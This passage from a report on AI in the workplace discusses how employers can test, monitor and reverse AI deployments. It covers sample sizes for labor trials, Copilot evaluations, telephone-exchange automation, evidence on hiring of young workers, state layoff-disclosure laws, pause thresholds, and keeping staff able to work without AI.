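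| The same change, randomising teams | 765 | 39 |
| Rise in yearly departures from 10% to 13%, randomising individuals | 1,770 | – |
| The same rise, randomising teams | 3,450 | 173 |
| The same rise over only six months (5% to 6.5%), randomising individuals | 3,770 | – |
| Fall in hiring from 2 to 1.6 people per team per year, randomising teams | 3,540 | 177 |

The fourth row uses the same correlation of 0.05, which may be too high for departures. The last row assumes that hires are independent. If head office sets one hiring budget for all teams, even 177 teams per arm will not be enough to detect the effect.

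A pilot large enough to show a gain in productivity can therefore miss an effect on jobs. With 392 people per arm, a rise in departures from 10% to 13% means about 51 departures in one arm and 39 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. The test would miss a rise of that size about three times in four, and would reach 80% power only if departures rose to about 17%. But a rise to 13% would still matter to the insurer, because after three years it would have lost 34 of every 100 original adjusters instead of 27.

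Testing more outcomes also increases the number of people needed. If the insurer ran eleven tests and applied the same correction as the Department for Work and Pensions, it would need about 677 people per arm instead of 392. Good baseline data can reduce the number needed. If people's results before and during the test have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier results cuts 392 to about 200. The adjustment helps less with departures, because everyone in the test was still employed when it began.

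Few employers have thousands of people in the same job. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that the firms willing to run field experiments tend to be large and well resourced, although most employees work in smaller workplaces. It proposes simulating a workforce with AI agents to narrow down rollout plans, but someone would still have to check the simulated reactions against real ones. Smaller employers can pool their staff in a joint trial through a trade association or a government agency. One of the 66 firms in the trial by Dillon and colleagues supplied only 68 workers.

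### What recent workplace trials measured

Microsoft, which employs three of the four researchers, recruited those 66 firms between September 2023 and April 2024. The researchers followed 7,137 participants, half of whom received Copilot, for up to 24 weeks. With about 3,570 people in each group, the trial was nearly large enough to detect a rise in half-year departures from 5% to 6.5%. But its data came from the software, so it measured how people spent their time and not whether they kept their jobs.

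The British government ran a larger trial with a weaker design. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) covers 20,000 employees in 12 public bodies over the last three months of 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Business and Trade (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025) took part in that trial and evaluated their own use, so the three reports are not independent.

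| Trial | Design | Labor effects measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Individuals randomised within 66 firms; 7,137 people; up to 24 weeks | Time on email, in meetings and on documents, including email outside working hours |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Volunteers and nominees compared with other staff; 1,716 and 2,535 survey responses; six months | Self-reported task time, job satisfaction and work quality |
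| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% by random draw; no comparison group for estimating effects; three months | Self-reported task time and satisfaction with the tool |
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 licences; no comparison group; three months | Self-reported time saved and views on work |

None of the four measured employment, hiring, pay or unaided skill. The closest any came to a finding about jobs was at the Department for Work and Pensions, where Copilot users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale than comparable staff did. However, only 48% of users and 27% of the comparison group answered the survey, and users who hoped to keep their licences had a reason to answer positively.

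The department's headline saving of 19 minutes a day also does not show how much of the working day Copilot freed, which an employer would need to know to predict Copilot's effect on staffing. The figure is an average across eight tasks, whose separate estimates range from 9 to 26 minutes and add up to 155.

The Department for Business and Trade was stricter about what counted as time saved. If a user discarded Copilot's output, or did a task only because the tool was available, its analysts counted the time as a loss. They found small savings on most tasks but no evidence that these had made the department more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement.

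The department also came close to running a randomised trial at no extra cost. It gave about 300 licences to a random sample of staff to make its users more representative. If it had used personnel records to compare those people with colleagues not selected in the same draw, it could have detected an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations without relying on volunteers.

Later trials may measure more labor effects. MIT Sloan's *The AI Work Redesign Playbook* describes pilot projects in health care jobs that researchers are designing with a hospital group and a union. The researchers expect that involving staff in the design will reduce burnout and turnover.

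### The mechanisation of US telephone exchanges

Some of the clearest evidence on labor effects comes from a rollout that nobody planned as an experiment. Until about 1920, operators at American telephone exchanges, most of them young women, connected almost every call by hand. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes, so each city has a clear date. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did so in March 1939.

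*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared 261 smaller cities that had switched to dial telephone service by 1940 with almost 2,600 that had not. AT&T did not choose the order at random, and larger cities tended to switch first. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore adjusted for city size and checked that young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch.

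After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired from. But the employment rate of young women who entered the labor market later did not fall, because other work grew, especially secretarial jobs and lower-paid restaurant jobs.

The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, they were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than their counterparts in cities that had not switched. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job, and women who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. An official who tracked only the employment rate of young women would have seen no harm, so a test of labor effects has to follow existing staff as well as new entrants.

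Feigenbaum and Gross could detect the new secretarial jobs because AT&T converted whole cities at a time, and each city was roughly its own labor market. A trial among the operators of one exchange would have shown only the job losses. A government or a large employer could copy this by staging a rollout region by region, with gaps long enough to compare the regions. The two-month expansion at Travelers left very little time for such a comparison.

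Researchers measured the labor effects in this case about a century later. The US census counted people only every ten years, and many women changed their names when they married. To follow 27,473 operators from one census to the next, the researchers had to use family trees that descendants had built online. Today, researchers could answer the same questions much sooner with payroll and tax records.

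The recovery in employment after mechanical switching may not recur with AI. Mechanical switching replaced one task in one industry, and secretarial work absorbed some would-be operators. AI may reach many office occupations at once, including secretarial work. Even with mechanical switching, recovery depended on demand elsewhere in the economy. Job losses appeared to dominate in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

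### What no single pilot can show

No single employer's test can measure every labor effect. A manager can note that a team did not replace someone who left, but nobody can list the people who would have applied. AT&T recorded turnover of up to 40% a year among its telephone operators, so each lost position had been filled by several women over a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that mechanisation may have closed off an entry-level job for 10–15% of the women in the most affected cohorts, although operators never made up more than about 4% of working women in that group at one time.

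Workers at rival firms are also missing from the data. If AI lets one insurer settle claims faster and win customers, it may hire more people while its competitors cut staff. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* warns that this can make estimates from adopting firms look better than the effect on the whole market.

A pilot cannot measure a change in market wages either. Giving a few hundred adjusters AI hardly affects what adjusters earn elsewhere. If every insurer adopts the system and wages fall, they fall for teams with and without AI, so the difference between the two groups stays at zero.

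A result also may not hold for later, stronger models. The Department for Work and Pensions cautions that its findings may not apply to newer versions of Copilot. The versions in these trials mostly summarised meetings and drafted text for people who remained in charge of the work, whereas the Travelers agent can take a customer through a whole claim report. An employer that used a 2024 trial to predict the effects of such an agent would be relying on evidence about a different technology. It can repeat the test with each major version if it still has a group working without AI.

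Public data have to fill the remaining gaps. Dillon and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that widespread use of chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours. In the United States, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) concludes that official statistics are far from giving a real-time picture of AI adoption and demand for skills. Much of the missing data belongs to companies such as LinkedIn and the payroll firm ADP, and the report suggests partnerships with such companies that would let the government publish summaries of their data.

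### How pilots become permanent

A pilot can turn into a full deployment without anyone deciding that it should, because people get used to the tool. In the Government Digital Service's trial, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 50% of users recalled being extremely interested in getting a licence, while 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. These answers are good evidence that staff liked the tool, but they can't be used to predict future hiring. Users' attachment to the tool also makes withdrawing it unpopular before anyone has measured its labor effects.

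Managers also adapt. If two people leave a team that uses AI and the team copes without replacing them, ending the pilot means recruiting and training two people. The pilot then creates lock-in, much as the temporary price cut does in Lambiotte's model.

Results may also arrive too late. The Department for Work and Pensions finished its surveys in March 2025, made a free version of Copilot available to all staff in April, and published its evaluation in January 2026. The free version was simpler than the product in the trial, and offering it may have been sensible. But the department then had no staff without access to Copilot, so it could not repeat the comparison over a longer period. Other organisations never get results, as when Canada cancelled its Phoenix pilot to protect the launch date.

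An employer can guard against this by having the pilot end by default. Access lapses on a set date after the results are due, unless a named manager renews it in writing. The comparison group stays in place until the manager decides, and the pilot's budget includes the cost of returning the work to people. A planned break of a few weeks at the end is useful even if the employer expects to renew, because it shows how well the teams still work without the system and how long they take to recover. The section on expiry dates covers court rulings on whether a pilot counts as a deployment.

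## Choosing indicators and the values that trigger a pause

An employer decides about a pilot once, when it ends, but a full deployment can run for years, and its effects on jobs may appear at any point. The employer therefore needs to check a few indicators regularly and, for the most important ones, set a value that triggers a pause.

### Indicators at three levels

An employer can find indicators in its own records, in industry data, and in what companies report to the state. The delays given for the employer's records are rough estimates.

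| Indicator | Source | Delay | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the firm** | | | |
| Vacancies not filled | Payroll list of leavers, matched to requests for replacements | One to three months | A budget freeze can stop all hiring, with or without AI |
| Junior hires | Payroll | Three months to a year, since many firms recruit once a year | Managers can relabel grades |
| Hours | Time records | Weeks | Salaried staff often don't record overtime |
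| Pay | Payroll | Up to a year, until the next pay round | Average pay rises when juniors disappear |
| Departures | Payroll | Six months or more, because few people leave | People stay put when other firms aren't hiring |
| Unaided test scores | Tests with the AI switched off | As short as the employer likes | Staff can practise for the test |
| **Across the industry** | | | |
| Employment by age and occupation | Payroll companies | About six weeks after the last month of data | The firms covered are not typical |
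| Job advertisements | Vacancy sites | Days to weeks | Some employers advertise jobs they don't intend to fill |
| **Public reporting** | | | |
| Layoff notices | State labor departments | None, since employers file before the layoff | They cover only large layoffs, and the employer names the cause |

Of these indicators, pay is the easiest to misread. If an office has 80 senior adjusters earning $90,000 and 20 juniors earning $50,000, average pay is $82,000. If the juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises by almost 10% even though nobody has had a raise.

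Vacancies and junior hires deserve the closest attention, because recent evidence suggests that AI affects hiring before it affects people who already have jobs.

### What payroll data show about young workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the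 other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not a count of lost jobs.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. These figures are therefore less reassuring for an insurer whose voice agent handles whole calls than for one whose adjusters use an assistant to draft letters.

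Researchers elsewhere also see the change in hiring. The Bank of Canada finds that people in highly exposed occupations have faced a higher risk of unemployment since 2019, mainly because those out of work find it harder to get a job. Gizmodo describes an Irish government report that reached a similar conclusion about AI and entry into work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

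### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less when they are compared for the same age groups. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. In the ADP data, employment for all ages combined also grew, by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample, so a sharp fall in their employment barely changes the total.

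The cause of the fall among young workers is disputed. A later Statistics Canada study of youth hiring found little evidence that AI was to blame (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). A weak economy would produce that pattern, and *The Weakest Link*, a report from the Canadian research centre CSLS, attributes the decline partly to the slowing economy. In the United States, economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that allowing for interest rates barely changed their result, and the gap has kept widening since rates peaked.

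Remote work is harder to rule out, because many of the jobs people can do from home are also exposed to AI. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new hires in four English-speaking economies. When they separated the two influences, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the ADP analysis, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. The results may differ partly because one team counted new hires and the other counted everyone employed.

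Other results depend on what the researchers measured or compared. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people ask the chatbot Claude to do and found the reverse of the ADP pattern, with real wage growth 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which compared white-collar employment with its 2005–2019 trend and found it 1.5 million jobs short. That estimate assumes the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

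The table also includes results from two other papers. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reviews the research, and the US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares new graduates by how exposed their fields of study are to AI.

| Source | Result | Months from ChatGPT's release to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Gap of 15% for exposed young workers in July 2025, and 19% in June 2026 | 33 for the first version |
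| *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* | Employment generally grew at every level of exposure | 38 |
| French Treasury | Young people's employment appears to be slowing; total effect of AI not yet measurable | 43 |
| Edlich and Slok | Slower pay growth, no detectable effect on employment | 44 |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | Most exposed graduates start with employment 5 points lower and earnings 13% lower | 45 |
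| Irwin and Brown, on the Burning Glass report | 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the old trend implies | 48 |

The changes began much earlier than these dates suggest. The gap in hiring rates in the ADP data opened after 2022, and white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023. It took years to collect enough data to distinguish the changes from noise. Some of the changes may also have begun too early for AI to be the cause. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, dates similar hiring effects in the US and UK from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year.

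Measurement is getting faster. The ADP figures for June 2026 came out on 12 August, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) announce monthly updates in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. But the claims office in the first section had ten months before reverting became impractical. If it had waited for the first version of the ADP study, it would have missed that limit by almost two years. Industry data can show an employer what to look for, but the trigger has to use the employer's own records.

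### "No effect found" and "no effect"

The ADP study also shows how easily a reader can mistake a weak test for good news. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for interest rates, remote work and education together, the gap of 17.9 points fell to 8.0, with a standard error of 5.7. The 95% confidence interval is

−8.0 ± 1.96 × 5.7, or from −19.2 to +3.2 points.

The interval includes both zero and the full 17.9-point fall. The effect is therefore not significant by the usual standard, but the data are compatible with a very large effect as well as with none. It would be a misreading to report this result as "AI has no effect on young workers."

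Most of the reduction comes from controlling for education, which economists can interpret in two ways. Jobs for graduates may be shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

An employer can avoid mistaking an imprecise estimate of zero for evidence of no effect by deciding beforehand how large an effect would matter. Suppose the employer would act on a 5-point fall in junior employment. An estimate of zero with an interval from −3 to +3 rules out a fall that large, so the employer can carry on. If the interval instead runs from −15 to +15, the estimate doesn't justify either carrying on or stopping, so the employer needs more data.

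### Layoff notices and employer reports

Several US states now want employers to report on AI and jobs. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice before they lay off 50 or more people at one site. New York's version applies to employers with at least 50 staff and to layoffs of 25 people or a third of a site. Since March 2025, employers there have also had to state on the notice form whether automation played a part. *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, from the human-resources association SHRM, calls this the first such state requirement but notes that there is no settled definition of an AI-related layoff.

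Even a complete count of the employers who tick New York's box would be a poor measure of AI's total effect on jobs, because an insurer files no notice when it leaves 40 vacancies unfilled or dismisses 20 people from an office of 100.

Connecticut followed with SB 5. National Law Review's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* (2026) explains that since 1 October 2026, employers who file a federal layoff notice have had to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI "or another technological change". Employers can therefore answer yes even when the layoffs are unrelated to AI, and the requirement applies only to layoffs that meet the higher federal thresholds.

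The AI Labor Information Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2026, would close the largest gap. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), it covers businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded ones. Each year, these businesses would estimate how many people they displaced or hired because of AI, how hours changed, and how many positions they left unfilled. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it at the end of August. She has until the end of the year, and if she signs, the first reports are due on 1 March 2027.

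The bill would be more useful to legislators than to anyone deciding whether to reverse a particular deployment. A company that stopped filling vacancies in January would report it in March of the following year, fourteen months later. The maximum fine for not reporting is $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which a large insurer could easily pay.

California has begun with studies. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order N-6-26 requires the state's labor agency to recommend changes to the layoff-notice law so that it gives early warning. The employment department must also build a dashboard from unemployment insurance data and report twice a year, through 2027, on what businesses say about technology and hiring. If the dashboard relies on benefit claims, it will miss most new graduates, who have no previous job to base a claim on.

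### Why employers misstate the cause

Employers can have reasons to hide or exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. An employer that admits to replacing people with AI may anger its staff and customers, and may worry about how legislators will use the admission. An earlier version of the New York bill would have taxed companies that cut jobs because of AI. The bill's sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax, but an employer filling in the first report could reasonably expect it to return.

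On the other hand, the French Treasury notes that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons. A chief executive who tells investors that AI made 4,000 jobs unnecessary sounds more capable than one who admits to hiring too many people.

The available counts differ widely, as these motives would suggest. National Law Review reports that SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoff announcements by 1 July 2026, and that employers cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of them. In a June Gallup poll, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. SkillSyncer counts announcements, in which AI may be one of several causes, while Gallup asked individuals for the main cause, which their employer may never have told them.

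Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused a job cut. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive without directly replacing them, so AI's contribution to a job cut is ambiguous. Suppose ten claims adjusters with an AI assistant can do the work of eleven, and the eleventh retires. A manager who leaves the post empty could attribute the decision to the assistant, the budget or a quiet year for claims.

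Legislators could avoid much of this by asking employers what they did instead of why. An employer knows when it introduced a system, which tasks the system does, and how many people it hired at each level before and after. Statisticians could then compare employers that adopted early with similar ones that adopted late. They would still have to adjust for the reasons some adopted first, but they would not have to rely on each employer's opinion of its own motives.

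### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger includes an indicator, a threshold, an observation period, a person responsible and a required action. Suppose the insurer from the previous section has given AI to 40 of its 80 teams. Each team has 20 people and loses two in a typical year, so the AI teams together lose about 20 people a quarter.

| Part | The insurer's choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Leavers from the AI teams for whom no manager has requested a replacement within 30 days |
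| Threshold | 5 of 20 |
| Observation period | One quarter, checked in the week after it ends |
| Person responsible | The chief risk officer, whose bonus does not depend on savings from the AI |
| Required action | No further team gets the AI and no manager removes a post until a review has reported |

The insurer should also write down how it calculates the figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues originally reported a headline gap of 13% for July 2025, using a method that adjusted for changes at each firm. Their current, simpler method gives 15% for the same month. A government that had promised to act at 14% would have acted under the current method but not the original one, and officials could have argued for whichever suited them.

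If nobody delivers the figures on time, the insurer should treat the threshold as crossed. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid a pause will be to stop collecting them. The chief risk officer should also look at the 40 teams without AI. If they have left just as many posts empty as the teams with AI, the likely cause is a company-wide hiring freeze.

### False alarms and late detection

A low threshold catches harm early but often reacts to chance, and a high one does the opposite. Suppose managers normally leave 10% of posts unfilled. If the true share is u and managers decide independently, the probability that at least k of 20 posts stay empty in a quarter is

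P(k) = Σ C(20, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 20,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i posts from 20. With u at its normal 10%, this gives the chance of a false alarm. With u at 20% or 30%, it gives the chance of detecting a real change.

The error costs come from the earlier example, in which the deployment has a 70% chance of gaining $10 million a year and a 30% chance of losing $15 million. With AI in half the business, each quarter of undetected harm costs about $1.9 million. A needless review that delays the other 40 teams by a quarter forgoes $1.25 million. Needlessly reversing a good deployment costs about $50 million, half the earlier figure. The last two columns show the expected cost of a false alarm in the first year plus the expected cost of waiting for a true one, assuming the bad case raises the unfilled share to 30%.

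| Empty posts that set off the trigger | False alarm within a year | Detects a rise to 30% within nine months | Detects a rise to 20% within nine months | Expected cost if it starts a review | Expected cost if it starts a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 43% | Over 99% | 93% | $1.0 million | $15.9 million |
| 5 of 20 | 16% | 99% | 75% | $0.9 million | $6.4 million |
| 6 of 20 | 4% | 93% | 48% | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |
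| 7 of 20 | 1% | 78% | 24% | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |
| 8 of 20 | Under 1% | 54% | 9% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The best threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only starts a review, five empty posts is best, because a false alarm does little harm. If it starts a reversal, seven is best. The insurer can use both, starting a review at five and returning the work to humans at seven. The relevant period is nine months because the claims office needs one of its ten months to decide.

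Some employers would rather wait for two bad quarters in a row. A rule of four or more empty posts in each of two successive quarters performs much like a rule of six in a single quarter. It gives a false alarm in 5% of years, and within nine months it detects a rise to 30% in 88% of cases and a rise to 20% in 49%. A single odd event, such as a late budget, cannot trigger the two-quarter rule, an advantage the calculation leaves out.

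The probability that an alarm is genuine depends on how likely harm was beforehand. At a threshold of five, an alarm in the first quarter is genuine 88% of the time if the bad case had a 30% chance. If it had only a 5% chance, slightly more than half of such alarms are false. Adding indicators raises the chance of a false alarm. An insurer that watched six independent indicators, each as prone to false alarms as this one, would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The insurer would do better to attach triggers to two or three indicators and use the rest to investigate.

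The fact that a trigger has not fired is also weak evidence that all is well. If the true share of empty posts doubled from 10% to 20%, a threshold of seven would still not be reached within nine months about three times in four.

### How people game a trigger

If a project must pause when an indicator reaches a set value, people who want the project to continue have a reason to change the indicator's value. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

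A manager could request a replacement within the 30 days and then reject every candidate. To detect this, the chief risk officer can check how many of the requested replacements had started work six months later. A manager could also delete the post, which would defeat an indicator based on open vacancies. The insurer's indicator starts from the payroll list of leavers, so it still counts a deleted post as empty.

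Firms and staff can manipulate other indicators too. A firm can meet a target for junior hires by recruiting graduates and giving them no claims to settle. In New York, it can avoid filing a layoff notice at a large site by laying off no more than 24 people at a time. Staff who know the date and cases of an unaided test can rehearse for it, and those who dislike the AI could do badly on purpose to trigger a pause. Unannounced tests on recent real claims make rehearsal harder, and comparing the scores with the same people's results on ordinary manual work can expose a lack of effort.

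Managers can often distort an indicator without being dishonest. A manager who knows that a fifth empty post will stop the rollout may fill it with a temporary worker and sincerely believe the problem is solved. If people with different interests, such as employee representatives and the managers of teams without AI, can see the figures, someone is more likely to notice when the indicator no longer reflects conditions in the office.

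## Keeping people able to do the work

When a trigger requires a reversal, the insurer needs enough people who can still settle claims by hand. It can work out that number in advance from the service it must restore and the deadline. It can then check how many people it has, how well they work without AI, and how many former staff it could recall.

### How many people to keep

In a hypothetical 100-person department at an insurer, each person used to produce one unit of output. AI now does most of the work, and the insurer wants to be able to restore 60% of the old output within eight weeks. By then, the staff it has kept would work at 80% of their former level and recalled staff at 70%. Half of the former staff it asks to return would do so.

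If the insurer keeps 40 people, it cannot reach 60 units of output. Those 40 cover 32 units, and the other 28 require 40 recalled workers. Since only half of those asked return, the insurer would have to ask 80 people, but only 60 have left. If it asks all 60, 30 come back and total output reaches 53 units.

If K is the number of people kept, the plan works when

0.8K + 0.7 × 0.5 × (100 − K) ≥ 60.

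This gives K ≥ 55.6, so the smallest number that works is 56. The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Smallest number to keep |
|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| Practice keeps retained staff at 0.9 | 46 |
| Retained staff slip to 0.6 | 100 |
| A quarter of former staff return | 68 |
| No former staff return | 75 |
| The insurer has to restore only 50% | 34 |

Even keeping 56 employees is enough only on average. If the 44 former employees decide independently whether to return, there is a 44% chance that too few will. To be 95% sure of having enough, the insurer has to keep 63. In practice it may need to keep more, because former staff will tend to refuse together when rival insurers are hiring.

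A recall list also gets worse with age. If the share who would return drops from a half to a quarter over three years, an insurer that kept 56 people can restore only 52.5 units. (The section on carrying out a reversal covers the conditions that recalled workers set.)

The deadline matters because people improve once they resume the work. At the relearning rate used earlier, 0.2 a week, someone who has lost half their skill needs 4.6 weeks to get back to 0.8. If the insurer had to recover within days, all 100 people would still be at 0.5 and would together produce only 50 units.

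The insurer has to measure these skill levels with the AI switched off. The Finnish accountants' employer didn't notice their skill loss for years because nobody tested them, even though *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, describes skill loss as the most visible way that training with AI can fail. Measuring output with AI is a poor substitute for testing people without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it. Among those who had used the AI, scores from the first stage overstated later unaided performance by about 6%.

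### Why a firm may let the skill go

A firm may know how many practised people it needs and still have little reason to keep them. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model this choice over two periods. The AI has a capability α, which is its output when it works, and it fails with probability π. A worker has unaided skill s, which is lower than α. The firm chooses an engagement level h between 0 and 1, meaning how much of the work passes through the worker. Expected output is

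(1 − π)[α − δh(α − s)] + πs,

where δ is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result while the AI is working. Suppose α is 0.9, s is 0.6, π is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. Full engagement then lowers output from 0.87 to 0.735.

The firm gets its return in the next period, because engagement changes the worker's skill by

(1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s),

where φ is the rate of learning and γ the rate of erosion. Skill holds steady when h = γ/(φπ + γ). With the values that Singh and colleagues use in their illustrations (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), the required engagement is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Workers get less practice from a reliable system because they rarely have to take over from it.

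If workers cannot change employers, the firm values their skill only for when the AI fails, so greater future reliability reduces engagement, while greater future capability has no effect. In the paper's main illustration, the firm invests nothing in skill once it expects the AI to fail less than about 10% of the time. The worked examples assume failure rates of 35–72%, far above what most employers would accept from a system in charge of the work.

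A firm that might withdraw an AI system has more reason to invest in keeping people able to do the work, since they have to do it whether the system has broken down or managers have withdrawn it. If the system fails 5% of the time and the firm estimates a 30% chance of withdrawing it, the chance that people will have to do a given task is 33.5%. But a firm that doesn't expect to act on harm to its workers will leave withdrawal for that reason out of its estimate.

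### Who gets the practice when workers can leave

Without mobility, the firm in the model engages its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and building their skill adds the least to the wage bill.

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete for workers through the skills their jobs build. This competition favours people just below the AI's level, because their taking part reduces output only slightly and their future wages rise most with extra skill. Practice can therefore shift from the least skilled employees to the most skilled. That could leave an insurer with a few excellent adjusters and many who cannot work alone, even though it needs 60 units of ordinary output.

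Mobility also changes the effect of better AI. With mobility, more capable AI raises engagement because workers have more to learn and the job becomes more attractive. More reliable AI can raise or lower engagement. In one example, engagement is highest when the AI fails about half the time.

The firm may also invest too little overall. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that employers would not pay for general training, since a trained worker can leave or demand a wage that reflects the new skill. Singh and colleagues find the same when workers respond only weakly to the skill a job offers. Firms with mobile workers then invest no more than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and usually less. In their numerical example with two identical firms, one keeps its workers fully engaged and earns 7.465 per worker, while the other does not engage them at all and earns 7.732 because it can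 later hire workers its rival trained.

A Boston Consulting Group survey fits this account. *Is AI deskilling you?* (The News International, 2026) reports that half of the more than 70 senior executives surveyed said critical skills were eroding in their organisations, but only one firm in ten had a plan. Some of the firms without a plan may have decided that the skills were not worth the money. Employers have more reason to preserve knowledge that rivals can't use, such as the Canadian government's pay rules.

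A practice requirement that covered the whole industry would remove the free rider's advantage. US airlines already work under one.

### What airlines require

Autopilots do most of the flying, but pilots have to be able to take over at once. eCFR's *Pilots*, part of the US federal regulations, requires airline pilots to have practised several manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator within the 24 months before they serve on a flight. These manoeuvres include slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, and flying without a reliable airspeed reading. Pilots must also practise stall recovery with an instructor. The limit for bounced-landing recovery is 36 months.

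*Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends that pilots periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when the captain judges that conditions allow it. It also recommends that airlines have a policy for restoring pilots' proficiency after short and long absences. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. It warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that the results may not show their real skill, and suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance or automatic thrust.

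Even here, skill measurement has lagged behind the requirements. A 2016 federal audit found that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual flying skills, according to Aviation Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, according to PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*. The 24-month limit is a legal minimum, not a measurement of how long a skill lasts.

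Pilots also have an advantage over staff whose work is fully automated, because they usually take off and land by hand.

### Drills with the system off

An insurer can adapt the airline model by repeating the planned break suggested for the end of a pilot program. It turns off the AI for one team for two weeks and records the team's output each day to get the skill levels for the capacity calculation. The drill can also reveal missing steps and broken software.

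The drill should last long enough for people to adjust to working without AI. A one-day drill could record their initial reaction but end before they recover. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 354 people, in which some participants solved fraction problems with an AI assistant, then lost access to it without warning. On the next three problems, they did worse than the control group and gave up more readily.

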